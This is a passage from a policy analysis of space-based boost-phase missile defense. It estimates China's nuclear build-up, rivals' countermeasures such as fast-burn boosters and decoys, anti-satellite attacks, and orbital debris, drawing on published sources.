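| 2025 | Low 600s | More than 1,000 by 2030 |

The best-known count of China's warheads from outside government comes from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group. Its analysts count launchers using satellite images, military parades and official documents, talk privately to officials, and then assign warheads to each type of missile. They estimated 290 warheads in late 2019 and 320 in 2020. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) raised the estimate to about 600, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) raised it to about 620.

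The 2020 estimates of China's warheads by the Pentagon and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) differed mostly because they used different definitions. According to FAS's *The Pentagon’s 2020 China Report*, the Pentagon estimated "operational" warheads, while FAS included some that it assumed China had made for missiles and submarines not yet in service. Without those and a few old bomber weapons, FAS would have counted about 215.

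The two estimates now agree, but they are not independent. Kristensen and colleagues can reach the Pentagon's figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Without those warheads, their total could be as low as 460. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also gives 620, but it draws on the same researchers' work.

The projections are less reliable than the counts. In 1984 the Pentagon's intelligence agency expected China to have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it expected more than 460 by 2020. Both forecasts were far too high. The forecast made in 2020 was too low, since China had doubled its stockpile by the 2022 report. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2024* (Kristensen, Korda and Johns, 2024) noted that the projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035 appeared to just extend the growth rate of 2019 to 2021.

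The stockpile had grown by about 100 warheads a year since 2020 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Production then slowed, and the Pentagon reported that the stockpile stayed in the low 600s through 2024.

### From empty desert to loaded silos

China started building three silo fields in its northern deserts in March 2020, and outside analysts found them in satellite images in 2021. Yumen has 120 silos, Hami has 110, and Yulin (also called Hanggin Banner) has 90. China is also adding 30 silos for an older liquid-fueled missile, the DF-5.

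Six years later, the fields are still unfinished. Kristensen and colleagues saw construction continuing at all three, including new tunnels at Yumen in March 2026, and think full operation may be some years away. Corruption caused part of the delay. US intelligence found that some silo lids didn't work properly, and in the spring of 2024 more than 30 silos at Yumen had covers over them, probably for repairs. Still, China had built those silos far enough to need repairs within about four years of breaking ground.

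The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of the 320 silos with missiles of the DF-31 family. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading, though China may have loaded missiles when no satellite was photographing the silos.

The table turns these figures into average yearly rates.

| Measure | Start | Latest | Average per year |
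|---|---|---|---|
| Silos in the three fields | None in March 2020 | 320 in early 2026, some unfinished | 53 |
| New silos with missiles (Pentagon) | None in March 2020 | More than 100 by about the end of 2024 | 21 |
| ICBM launchers (Pentagon) | About 100 in late 2019 | 550 in the 2025 report | 90 |
| ICBMs (Pentagon) | About 100 in late 2019 | 400 in the 2025 report | 60 |
| Warheads (Pentagon) | Low 200s in late 2019 | Low 600s at the end of 2024 | 80 |
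| Warheads (FAS) | 290 in late 2019 | About 620 in 2026 | A little over 50 |

The rate at which a rival adds missiles matters most for a boost-phase defense, but it is uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues count only 475 ICBM launchers, with missiles for a little over 300 of them, which would lower the rate to about 40 a year.

China could already respond without building more silos, because about 220 of its new ones may still be empty. Filling them would take less than four years at 60 missiles a year, or more than ten years at the rate China has loaded silos so far. But a careful designer of the defense would plan for every existing silo to be full from the start, so only missiles in additional silo fields would count as a response.

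### When a first strike comes before the launch

Adding missiles in silos helps a rival less if the attacker strikes first. Suppose the first strike destroys 93% of the missiles in silos, as in the example that left 20 of 300. Building 60 more missiles a year would then add only about four survivors a year, although the attacker would also need warheads for all the new silos, including any empty ones it couldn't distinguish from loaded ones.

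China has two ways to do better. One is to launch its missiles before the attacking warheads arrive, which is called launch on warning. According to the US Department of Defense, China's warning satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center in three to four minutes. In December 2024 China fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training center, as it would have to in such a counterstrike. If launching early works, the interceptors would again face nearly the whole force, and China would achieve this by changing how it operates missiles it already has. Kristensen and colleagues caution that the silos and satellites don't prove that China has formally adopted launch on warning.

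A rival can also put new missiles on trucks. China keeps mobile launchers in tunnels across large mountain areas, and Kristensen and colleagues think some would survive an attack by even a large nuclear power and be able to retaliate. But the defense needs fewer interceptors per missile when the missiles are scattered. So a rival should build mobile missiles if it mainly fears a first strike and dense silo fields if it mainly fears the satellites, and China is building both.

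### Uranium, missiles and crews

A modern thermonuclear warhead typically uses plutonium in its first stage and highly enriched uranium in its second. China stopped making both for weapons in 1987. Zhang (2026), in *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion*, estimates that China had 2.9 tonnes of plutonium, enough for about 830 modern warheads at about 3.5 kg each, and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 700 at about 20 kg each. Kristensen and colleagues think the same stocks might be enough for about 1,000 warheads. The estimates differ because nobody outside China knows exactly how much material each design uses.

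By Zhang's figures, 1,000 warheads would require about 6 tonnes of new uranium. China's enrichment plant at Emeishan, which is outside civilian oversight, could have produced about 120 tonnes by 2025, enough for 6,000 warheads, if it had made nothing else. Zhang says the evidence that China is using the plant for weapons is circumstantial, since China also has a fast-growing nuclear power program. But its civilian reactors don't need Emeishan's output.

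Plutonium may then become the tighter limit. At 3.5 kg per warhead, 1,000 warheads need 3.5 tonnes, 0.6 tonnes more than China's old stock. Two new breeder reactors at Xiapu could supply about 330 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year by some estimates, enough for roughly 95 warheads. China says the reactors are for civilian use only. It planned to start the first in 2023, but the Pentagon thought that reactor was probably still in testing in 2025.

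China could be running out of its old uranium, which would explain the recent slowdown, since 620 warheads is close to Zhang's limit of 700. Corruption investigations could also have caused it by disrupting the weapons industry. The Pentagon does not explain the slowdown.

None of this limits the number of missiles. China could put one warhead on each of 600 ICBMs and stay within its old stocks of fissile material, if it gave up its other nuclear weapons. Unarmed missiles would need none.

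Missile production is the more important limit here. Between the Pentagon's 2024 and 2025 reports, China added 50 ICBM launchers and no ICBMs, leaving 150 more launchers than missiles. China may be able to produce missiles faster than this suggests. Kristensen and colleagues cite a CNN investigation which found that missile production sites and others linked to the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, had grown by 21 million square feet since early 2020. Since 2018, China has also built nearly all of its roughly 550 DF-26 missiles, which can reach Guam but not the US mainland. That is about another 75 missiles a year, though a DF-26 is smaller than an ICBM and some of its production lines couldn't be used to make ICBMs.

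China also needs people to operate the missiles. An ICBM brigade has traditionally operated six to 12 launchers, so the new fields would have needed at least 27 brigades. The whole Rocket Force has about 45. China seems to have avoided the problem by making each field a single brigade, which is how the Pentagon lists them. Experienced commanders may be scarcer. In 2023 China removed the Rocket Force's top two officers and replaced them with men from the navy and air force.

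### Loading warheads from storage

Russia and the United States could deploy more warheads without making new ones, because both keep warheads in storage and many of their missiles can carry more than they do now. New START, the treaty that capped their deployed long-range weapons, has expired (Choi, 2026, *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*).

FAS's 2020 figures list 400 deployed American ICBMs with one warhead each, and 800 ICBM warheads including those in storage. Loading them all would double the number of warheads on the same 400 missiles. Russia's total arsenal gives only an upper limit on how many warheads it could load onto ICBMs. Breaking Defense (2025) put that arsenal at 5,459 warheads, compared with 5,177 for the United States, but such totals include bombs, short-range weapons and retired warheads that could not go on an ICBM.

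Loading more warheads onto existing missiles should be quicker than building new missiles, because the warheads, missiles and silos already exist. But it doesn't give the interceptors more targets. Suppose 20 surviving missiles face a defense that stops 90% of missiles. If each missile carries three warheads instead of one, the average number of warheads that arrive rises from two to six, but the chance that none arrives stays at 12%. The change makes little difference to a leader who would accept no arriving warheads, but a leader who might have accepted two would have to reconsider.

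China has less to gain from this option for now. It stores nearly all its warheads away from their launchers, so loading them would make the force readier rather than larger. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the DF-31 carries one warhead, because they doubt China has a warhead small enough for the missile to carry several, and the extra weight would shorten its range. The larger DF-41 can carry up to three. If China put fully loaded DF-41s in all 320 new silos, it would need 960 warheads, half again as many as it has now.

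### The Soviet pace

A determined country can build missiles faster than China's recent average of 60 a year. By common Western estimates, the Soviet Union went from around 200 ICBMs in the mid-1960s to about 1,500 by the early 1970s. That is close to 200 a year, three times China's rate, though most of these missiles were simple models with one warhead.

At that pace, a rival would add about 2,000 missiles during a ten-year build of the constellation, or about 650 if advanced AI shortened the build to 3.3 years. If the rival put one year's output into a field like Hami, the defender would need nearly 50,000 more interceptors to take one shot at each missile.

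The Soviet Union spent a far larger share of its income on the military than China does today. But China has a much bigger industrial base than the Soviet Union had, so it might match the Soviet production rate with a smaller share of its income. The Soviet figure is best treated as an indication of what a frightened superpower can do over several years, once its production lines are running.

### Was China responding to anything?

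These rates show what China's factories can do. Analysts disagree about why China expanded its arsenal, so it is unclear whether the rates also show how it would respond to a missile defense.

*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026), which draws on Chinese-language sources, makes the most detailed case that China is expanding its nuclear force in response to the United States. Zhang argues that China has always sized its force against its main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building once it could hit Soviet cities. After 2011 China's leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary, and they set the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016. Their chief worry was that American weapons could destroy most of China's missiles and that missile defenses could stop the rest.

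Orbital interceptors could not have been the cause, because China broke ground almost five years before President Trump ordered Golden Dome. American defenses at the time were not meant to stop Chinese missiles. But Zhang describes a worry about a first strike and a defense working together, and a disarming defense would probably work that way too.

An older explanation gives politics a larger role. As the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2021) pointed out, China had worried about American missile defense and conventional precision weapons for decades without a massive nuclear build-up. Its leaders had other priorities and saw no immediate threat. Then their view of the United States changed as disputes with the West grew. Goldstein's *Raising the Minimum* (2022) also listed the collapse in relations as a cause, alongside missile defense and American nuclear doctrine.

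Other motives have little to do with missile defense. The US Department of Defense thinks China increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to keep other countries out of a conventional war, which would matter most in a war over Taiwan. Kristensen and colleagues list national prestige and improvements in the Indian and Russian arsenals among many likely causes. They also note that the silo fields are beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, which suggests that planners also wanted to protect the silos from conventional attack.

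Zhang's account fits the timing best, but it doesn't rule out the others. A government that wanted a bigger arsenal for status would still have reason to blame American defenses. If Taiwan or status was the main motive, the build-up is evidence of China's capacity but not of how quickly it would react to satellites. If Zhang is right, China took about four years after setting the scale of the force to break ground, and nearly five more to load the first 100 silos. China began that nine-year response from scratch, without the pressure of satellites overhead, and it now has the silos, the factories and a working design.

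## How fast a rival can change its missiles and flight paths

When a rival adds missiles to a field, the number of interceptors needed grows in proportion. Redesigning the missiles can raise that number much faster, because it depends on the inverse square of each interceptor's reach, and a shorter burn cuts that reach. Without changing the burn time, a rival can also give the defender more objects to hit or send its warheads around ground-based defenses.

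### Shorter burns

When Canavan and Teller argued for Brilliant Pebbles in 1990, the physicist Richard Garwin replied that the Soviet Union could build fast-burn boosters, missiles that finish their powered flight sooner. According to Stein and colleagues, he thought a solid-propellant missile with one warhead could burn out in 100 seconds if it were just 5% heavier. A report to the Fletcher panel, an early commission on Reagan's missile defense program, reportedly estimated that a 60-second burn would reduce the payload by less than 20%.

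Suppose China filled Hami with 100-second missiles. With a 4 km/s interceptor and a 30-second release time, the calculation changes as follows:

- The interceptor has 70 seconds to fly instead of 160, so its reach is 280 km, or 305 km with the field's radius added.
- A circle of that radius covers 292,000 square kilometers, about a fifth of the earlier area.
- The absentee ratio rises from 248 to about 1,180.
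- One interceptor in reach for each of 110 missiles takes about 130,000 in orbit, up from 27,300.

The next table repeats the calculation for other burn times. The last column gives the defender 45 more seconds before firing.

| Burn time | Interceptors, 30-second release | Interceptors, 75-second release |
|---|---|---|
| 190 s | 27,300 | 51,400 |
| 150 s | 47,400 | 114,000 |
| 120 s | 81,500 | 287,000 |
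| 100 s | 130,000 | 773,000 |
| 60 s | 575,000 | Burnout comes before firing |

At 715 kg each, 130,000 interceptors would weigh about 93,000 tonnes, and replacing them every five years would take 26,000 a year. With faster interceptors, at 6 km/s, the defender would need only about 61,000, but their total mass would rise to 112,000 tonnes.

These figures are still too favorable to the defense, because the formula ignores altitude. The omission makes little difference for today's solid-propellant missiles, which burn out at about 200 km, only 100 km below an interceptor in a 300 km orbit. Fast-burn missiles would burn out much lower. If a missile that burns for 100 seconds stopped burning at 120 km, interceptors would use so much of their range descending that the defender would need about 210,000 of them. A missile that burns for 60 seconds might stop at 90 km. An interceptor would then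 have to descend 210 km, but at 4 km/s it could travel only 120 km in the 30 seconds available, so no number of such interceptors would be enough.

North Korea first flew the Hwasong-15 in November 2017 and the faster-burning Hwasong-18 in April 2023. By the American Physical Society's estimates, the shorter burn quadrupled the number of interceptors needed against each missile. North Korea is one of the world's poorest nuclear states, and it made this change in about five and a half years, probably without orbital interceptors in mind.

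### What a fast burn costs the attacker

Ashton Carter, who later became US defense secretary, reviewed American studies of fast-burn boosters for Congress in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984). Studies for the Defense Department had found that a missile about the size of the ten-warhead American MX could burn out in less than a minute if it carried 25% less payload. Small single-warhead missiles could also burn out that quickly, at an estimated $10 million to $15 million each in an order of 1,000, or two to three times the MX's cost per warhead.

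A fast burn also makes a missile harder to aim. Below about 90 km the air is still too dense for a missile to release its warheads very accurately or to release light decoys. A missile that needs to do either has to keep working for another 10 to 15 seconds at higher altitude, where interceptors have a better chance of hitting it. This matters a lot to a state that wants to destroy silos, but much less to one that wants to retaliate against cities, where a small aiming error makes little difference.

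These estimates come from paper studies that don't agree exactly on the penalty. Russia's Topol missile burns for 186 seconds, and Russia reportedly designed its successor, the Topol-M, to burn much faster in order to complicate defenses. But American and Russian solid-propellant missiles still burn for about three minutes. Neither country has faced orbital interceptors, so neither has had a strong reason to build missiles that burn faster.

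### Separate propulsion for each warhead

If a missile's warheads share a bus, an interceptor that hits it soon after the engines stop can still destroy most of them. A rival can prevent this by giving each warhead its own small propulsion unit, so that an interceptor arriving after the engines stop can hit only one of several targets.

At first this doesn't affect the constellations in the Hami example, which already have to hit the missile before burnout. But a defender who was counting on extra time after burnout would lose it, and would then need twice as many interceptors against a field of Sarmats.

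A more radical version replaces the missile's last stage with the separate units, so that the warheads separate while still accelerating. If a missile that now burns for 190 seconds split up a minute before burnout, the defender would have only 130 seconds from launch to intercept all its warheads together, and the Hami constellation would have to grow to about 67,000.

Russia tested separate propulsion for each warhead in 2017, and Wright cites reports that its new Yars-M missile uses this in place of a final stage. Some analysts think China's DF-61, which appeared in a parade in September 2025, does too, but they infer this from how China names its missiles. The extra motors take up weight that could have gone to warheads. The DF-31 would gain little from separate propulsion because it probably carries only one warhead.

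### Flying lower and timing the launch

A depressed trajectory is a flatter, lower flight path that gets a missile to its target sooner. It reduces the missile's range and exposes it to more heat and stress. Stein and colleagues think it would suit submarines best, and a submarine can make up for lost range by sailing closer to the target.

Flying lower does little on its own to weaken a boost-phase layer. If the missiles at Hami burned out at 100 km instead of 200 km, interceptors would have to descend farther, but the constellation would have to grow by only about 8%. The effect is larger against a fast-burn booster, because the interceptor has little range to spare. It is also larger for a defense designed to intercept in midcourse as well, because a lower flight is shorter.

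A rival could also time its launches to exploit the satellites' movement. It might fire missiles from a silo field first, wait for the interceptors overhead to attack them, and then fire mobile missiles from farther along the same orbital track, where the used interceptors would have left a gap. Stein and colleagues note that a defender can limit this by spreading its satellites over many tracks. The tactic needs no new hardware, but the rival would have to predict how the defense would respond to an attack that nobody had tried.

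### Southern routes and weapons in orbit

American missile defense radars and interceptors mostly face north, because the shortest routes from Russia, China and North Korea pass near the Arctic. A missile with enough range can instead fly over the South Pole. Fractional orbital bombardment, which puts the warhead briefly into orbit, lets the attacker approach from more directions.

The Soviet Union first tested an orbital bombardment weapon in 1965, put it into service in 1969 and retired it in 1983. American officials say China sent a glide vehicle around the world in the summer of 2021 and brought it down on Chinese territory. Peters (2025) warns in *A Missile Defense Review for the United States* that both Russia and China are exploring orbital bombardment.

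This is the countermeasure that orbital interceptors handle best. The missile still has to rise past the same satellites, so the numbers in the Hami calculation don't change. Reaching orbit also takes more speed than an ordinary ICBM flight, so the missile can carry less payload. But any warheads that the boost-phase layer misses would avoid the ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California by taking the southern route. A builder who wanted those sites as a second layer would have to add sensors and interceptors facing south.

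### Sarmat's sixteen years

Russia's Sarmat, a heavy liquid-propellant missile, is meant to have enough range to fly a southern route. Development seems to have begun in about 2010, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reports that the first tests slipped from 2015 to 2017 and that Russia missed its 2018 target for putting the missile into service.

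Flight testing went worse. Sarmat's first successful test was in April 2022. TWZ's *Russia Plans To Deploy Sarmat ICBM Operationally Later This Year* describes a failure in February 2023 and another in September 2024 that destroyed the launch site. RUSI's *Russia's Sarmat Test Failure* says propulsion problems may have caused the second failure. The next success was on May 12, 2026. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Slates Sarmat ICBM Deployment for Late 2026* (2026), the commander of Russia's missile forces then told President Putin that the first regiment would be in place at Uzhur, in Siberia, by the end of the year.

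Russia may already have loaded its first Sarmat missile into a silo. Shoaib (2026), in *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service*, reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies analyzed images from June showing a crane and loading equipment around a silo at Uzhur, but not the missile itself. Russia has previously waited for three successful flights before putting an ICBM into service. Outsiders can confirm two for Sarmat, though the institute saw signs of another test in October.

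Russia took about 16 years to get Sarmat from the start of development to what may be its first loaded silo, longer than the eight to twelve years a 27,000-interceptor constellation might take to build without advanced AI. But Sarmat is a poor guide to how long a fast-burn booster would take, because it is a huge liquid-propellant missile and short burns are easier with solid propellant. Politics as well as defenses shaped the choice of Sarmat, and The Insider attributes Russia's continued interest in such missiles partly to the bureaucratic power of the organizations that design them.

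The EU consortium says Sarmat has a shorter boost phase, designed to complicate interception by systems such as Golden Dome. Its burn time isn't public. Stein and colleagues used 245 seconds, a figure for the older SS-18. If Sarmat burned for 200 seconds, the constellation needed against 34 of them would grow from about 5,500 to 8,500.

### Missiles without warheads

A defender that can't tell unarmed missiles from armed ones has to target both. Each missile China added to a salvo from Hami, armed or not, would require another 248 interceptors in orbit. Building and launching them would cost about $1.1 billion at Stein and colleagues' best-case price. The American Physical Society estimates that an additional ICBM would cost about $20 million, based on the US Minuteman III. Even if the missile cost five times that much, the defender would spend about ten times as much as the attacker.

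A convincing decoy has to give off as much heat as a real ICBM. *Booster Characteristics* concluded that this made decoy boosters attractive only in certain circumstances. A decoy would not need a warhead and could use cruder guidance, but the rival would still have to build a large rocket and somewhere to launch it. A state that can make one more missile would normally prefer to arm it. China might be an exception if it runs short of plutonium before missiles.

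A cheaper decoy would imitate only the first stage. Stein and colleagues imagine China regularly launching research rockets that look like a DF-31 early in flight, so that a highly automated defense would waste interceptors on them. Waiting until 75 seconds after launch should make the rockets easier to tell from missiles, but it would nearly double the size of the Hami constellation, so the decoys could be very expensive for the defender even if they never fooled it.

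### Decoys in midcourse

Light decoys matter only once a missile gets past the boost-phase layer, but a missile can release them quickly. A 2011 Defense Science Board review of a dozen missiles, cited by Wright, found that the missiles could release objects within 10 to 20 seconds of burnout.

Russia and China have worked on such decoys for decades. In 1999, American intelligence agencies thought both would probably be willing to sell the technology, and that newer missile states would have their own countermeasures by the time they flight-tested an ICBM. The American Physical Society points out that decoys made to look like warheads might need flight tests, which other countries could watch. A rival could instead disguise the warhead as a decoy, and might be able to test the disguise adequately indoors.

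The defender's record gives little reason for confidence. The existing American ground-based system hit its target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024. As of 2021, none of the tests had included the more complex countermeasures a capable enemy might use. Some included decoys, but these were deliberately much brighter or dimmer than the target. Lamb and Grego (2025), in *Golden Dome*, also call the decoy problem unsolved. Both worked on the American Physical Society study and are firm critics of the program, but the test record supports them on this point.

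### How much of the force has to change

However, Wilkening (2004) reasonably argues in *Airborne Boost-Phase Ballistic Missile Defense* that countermeasures to boost-phase interception are harder to devise than countermeasures to midcourse defense. A balloon decoy is much easier to make than a new rocket motor. A new missile also needs years of flight tests, which can go badly, as Sarmat's have.

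Old missiles also stay in service for a long time. In 1984, Carter thought it reasonable to assume as a baseline that within 15 to 20 years Soviet missiles would burn for about three minutes, as the MX did. More than 40 years later, Russia still has SS-18s, which burn for over four minutes. China is filling its silos with DF-31s now and would not want to scrap them in a few years.

But the rival doesn't have to replace all its missiles. Only about 23 of the original constellation's 27,300 interceptors would be close enough to reach a missile that burns for 100 seconds. If 50 of the rival's 110 missiles had fast-burn boosters, at least 27 would get through even if every interceptor hit its target.

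Faster-burning missiles would also help a rival that had suffered a first strike. A constellation of 10,000 interceptors could take two shots at each of 20 surviving missiles that burn for 190 seconds. If the missiles burned for 100 seconds, about eight interceptors would be in reach, so at least 12 missiles would escape without being shot at.

China could put such missiles in silos that are still empty and leave its DF-31s where they are. At its recent average of about 60 ICBMs a year, it could make 50 in less than a year. Developing the missile and setting up the production line would take almost all of the response time. For a country that already makes solid-propellant ICBMs, five to ten years seems reasonable, given North Korea's five and a half years between missiles and Russia's much slower progress with Sarmat. A 60-second booster would probably take longer than a 100-second one,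 because the Defense Department's studies are no substitute for a tested motor.

The times in this table are estimates for a rival with an established missile industry. The effects are for Hami's 110 missiles, with a 4 km/s interceptor and a 30-second release time unless the table gives other values.

| Measure | Effect on the constellation | Main cost to the rival | Time to field |
|---|---|---|---|
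| Launches timed to open a gap | Depends on the orbits | Risk of misjudging the defense | Months |
| Depressed trajectories with existing missiles | About 8% more interceptors | Range, heat and stress | Months, plus test flights |
| Rockets that imitate a first stage | Wasted interceptors, or 51,400 if the defender waits | Cheap rockets | Months if suitable rockets exist |
| Midcourse decoys already developed | None in boost phase; multiplies the targets in midcourse | Some payload | Months |
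| Unarmed full-size missiles | 248 more interceptors for each | Nearly the price of an ICBM | Months for the first few, then limited by production |
| Separate propulsion replacing the last stage | About 67,000 | Payload | Five to ten years; less for Russia |
| 100-second booster | About 130,000 | About 5% more weight | Five to ten years |
| 60-second booster | Out of reach at any number | Up to a quarter of the payload | Ten years or so |
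| New missile for southern or orbital routes | None in boost phase; avoids northern ground sites | Payload | Five to ten years; about 16 for Sarmat |

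## How fast a rival can attack the constellation

A rival may wait five to ten years for its first redesigned missile. Attacking the satellites could be quicker, because Russia and China already have anti-satellite weapons, which destroy, blind or disable satellites. Some can reach the orbits 300 to 500 km up that interceptors would use.

### Weapons that already exist

Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* uses public information to survey 13 countries' work on counterspace weapons. The United States, Russia and China have the most significant arsenals, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026).

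Ground-launched weapons have the longest test record. A missile carries a homing vehicle to the satellite's altitude, where the vehicle collides with the satellite and destroys it. Four countries have carried out destructive anti-satellite tests, according to CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026): the United States from 1959, the Soviet Union from 1963, China in 2007 and India in 2019.

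China's anti-satellite weapon, which American intelligence calls the SC-19, is a modified medium-range missile that can probably reach at least 1,000 km. Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) reports that China first fired it in July 2005 and used it to destroy one of its own weather satellites 18 months later. By April 2021, American intelligence judged that China had fielded missiles of this kind, possibly on mobile launchers. Russia has tested its equivalent, Nudol, about ten times with mixed results. The Space Review puts Nudol's reach at up to 850 km and considers it probably operational.

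A co-orbital weapon is a satellite that maneuvers close to its target before attacking. The Soviet Union had one in service from 1978 to 1993, according to Stein's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026). In April 2026 the head of US Space Command said that Russia was fielding operational co-orbital weapons (Ars Technica, *US Space Command*, 2026). Russia has sent four satellites to shadow American spy satellites. Co-orbital weapons are better suited to attacking a few valuable satellites than thousands of cheap ones in many different orbits.

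Lasers can blind a satellite's sensors, and jammers can cut its communications. Russia has given lasers to five of its missile divisions to hide their movements from satellites, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*. China has lasers that can damage sensors and, before 2030, could have lasers that can damage a satellite's structure. Secure World Foundation found that countries at war have so far used only non-destructive methods such as jamming. Jamming would work less well against interceptors that use their own sensors to find missiles, as Brilliant Pebbles was supposed to.

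### A gap over one silo field

Of the 27,300 interceptors in the Hami example, only about 110 can reach the field's missiles before burnout. A rival that wants its missiles to escape can ignore the rest, and it doesn't have to destroy all 110. If it destroys 30, or about 0.1% of the constellation, the remaining 80 can stop at most 80 missiles, so at least 30 get through.

China would need far more missiles to destroy the whole constellation than to destroy the 110 interceptors in reach of Hami. If it made anti-satellite missiles as fast as it has made DF-26s, about 75 a year, it would need about a year and a half to make one for each of those 110, and more than 360 years to make one for every interceptor in orbit.

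The gap in coverage would be brief, because orbital motion brings new satellites overhead in about 200 seconds. The rival would have to launch its missiles at almost exactly the right moment, which is easiest for a state that chooses when the war starts.

Retaliating after a first strike is harder because a state's anti-satellite missiles and their crews must also survive and coordinate with the remaining missiles. But the state has fewer interceptors to destroy. A constellation of 10,000 satellites would have about 40 in reach of 20 surviving missiles. Destroying 30 of those satellites would let at least ten missiles through.

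### Speed's 40 to 1

Roger Speed, an analyst at the laboratory that invented Brilliant Pebbles, worked out what such an attack would cost. Speed (1990), in *ASATs vs. Brilliant Pebbles*, compared the cost of the satellites with the cost of the missiles needed to open a gap:

cost ratio = satellite cost ÷ (share of satellites within reach × anti-satellite missile cost)

Speed assumed that a satellite cost $2 million, including launch, and an anti-satellite missile cost $0.5 million. If 10% of the constellation was within reach of the Soviet missile fields, the defender had to spend $20 million on ten satellites to have one in range. The attacker could destroy that one for $0.5 million, one-fortieth of what the defender spent.

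The 10% included interceptors that could reach the bus but not the booster. For a defense that had to hit boosters, Speed put the share at 1 or 2%, which raises the ratio to between 200 and 400 to 1.

The anti-satellite missile was cheap partly because it didn't have to reach orbit. Lifting an object to 500 km takes a rocket capable of about 3.5 km/s, while putting it into orbit at that height takes about 9.7 km/s. For the same payload, the first rocket can be a seventh of the size. Speed also assumed that every anti-satellite missile would hit and that the satellites had no defenses.

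Stein and colleagues caution that today's Russian and Chinese weapons probably cost much more than this. Their prices are secret, but the weapons closely resemble midcourse missile defense interceptors, so the last two rows of the table use a price of $30 million, about that of the US Navy's SM-3 Block IIA.

| Case | Satellite | Anti-satellite missile | Share in reach | Opening a gap | War of attrition |
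|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, hits on boosters or buses | $2 million | $0.5 million | 10% | 40 to 1 for the attacker | 4 to 1 for the attacker |
| Speed, hits on boosters only | $2 million | $0.5 million | 1–2% | 200–400 to 1 for the attacker | 4 to 1 for the attacker |
| Hami, Stein and colleagues' best-case price plus launch | $4.3 million | $30 million | 0.4% | 36 to 1 for the attacker | 7 to 1 for the defender |
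| Hami, CBO's average price | $22 million | $30 million | 0.4% | 180 to 1 for the attacker | 1.4 to 1 for the defender |

In a war of attrition, the rival shoots down satellites over months or years while the defender replaces them. Speed thought the Soviet Union would be more likely to choose this than a general war, because it could present the attacks as self-defense against weapons flying over its territory. The attacker would have won such a war at 1990 prices, but the defender would win at the higher missile price.

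Opening a gap still heavily favors the attacker. Even an anti-satellite missile that costs 60 times as much as Speed assumed is worth its price when each interceptor in reach requires 248 in orbit. If three out of four anti-satellite missiles missed, the attacker would still have a 9 to 1 advantage in the third row.

### Debris at 300 to 500 km

Shattering a satellite leaves fragments that can destroy others, so a rival might try to make the interceptors' orbits unusable. How long the fragments stay up depends mainly on altitude. China's 2007 anti-satellite test at 865 km left 3,536 pieces larger than 10 cm, which Secure World Foundation expects to stay in orbit for decades. Russia's November 2021 test of its Nudol anti-satellite missile left about 1,500 trackable pieces, according to the Space Force. The target satellite was at about 480 km, and most of the pieces fell back within about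 two years.

The difference comes from drag, which weakens quickly with height as the air thins. The air at 300 km is about 35 times as dense as at 500 km, and more than 3,000 times as dense as at 865 km. The table gives rough lifetimes at average solar activity for a light, flat fragment and for a compact one with a tenth of the area per kilogram.

| Starting altitude | Light fragment | Compact fragment |
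|---|---|---|
| 300 km | 2 days | 3 weeks |
| 400 km | 2 weeks | 5 months |
| 500 km | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 865 km | About 40 years | Centuries |

When the Sun is more active, the upper atmosphere expands and fragments fall several times faster. A collision also throws some pieces into higher orbits, where they last longer. Debris would therefore threaten interceptors at the lowest altitudes for weeks and those at the highest for a few years. GAO put the planned altitude of Brilliant Pebbles at about 400 km, where most of the debris would be gone within months.

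Debris from one satellite wouldn't close these orbits even while it lasted. Suppose a shattered interceptor left 100,000 pieces larger than 1 cm, each big enough to disable a satellite, spread evenly between 300 and 500 km:

- The region has a volume of about 115 billion cubic kilometers, so there would be one piece for every 1.2 million.
- A satellite with an area of 5 square meters, meeting debris at 10 km/s, sweeps through about 1,600 cubic kilometers a year.
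- Its chance of being hit in a year is therefore about 1 in 730.
- Across 27,300 satellites, that makes about 37 hits a year.

The owner would already be replacing about 5,400 satellites a year because of drag and wear. Shattering 110 interceptors at once would cause about 4,100 hits if the debris stayed in orbit for a full year, but at 300 or 400 km most of it would fall much sooner. Debris would make the constellation more expensive to maintain, but a rival that wanted to deny these orbits for long would have to keep creating more.

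The interceptors' owner would suffer most because it would have the most satellites there. But other countries would lose satellites too, and the International Space Station and China's Tiangong station orbit at these altitudes. The Space Force reports that debris recently damaged the window of a Chinese crew spacecraft, and China had to launch an empty one to replace it. China also has a growing stake in low orbit, having launched 368 satellites for two planned internet constellations by June 2026. Russia, which made only 17 orbital launches in 2025, has less to lose.

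### A nuclear explosion in space

On July 9, 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 km above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion disabled at least six satellites, a significant share of those then working, and put out streetlights in Hawaii, 1,400 km away. *FAQ* (Samson, Walton and Brett, 2024) describes two ways such an explosion damages satellites.

X-rays, gamma rays and ultraviolet light from a nuclear explosion in space immediately damage the solar cells and electronics of satellites in direct line of sight, though the effect weakens with distance. If the explosion were at 400 km, the Earth would shield nearly nine-tenths of the other satellites at that height.

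The second effect takes longer but reaches much farther. The Earth's magnetic field traps charged particles from the explosion, and satellites absorb radiation each time they pass through these particles. In low orbit the particles take nearly 300 days to disperse, and the risk is greatest in the first 10 to 20 days. Most commercial satellites have no special protection against this radiation.

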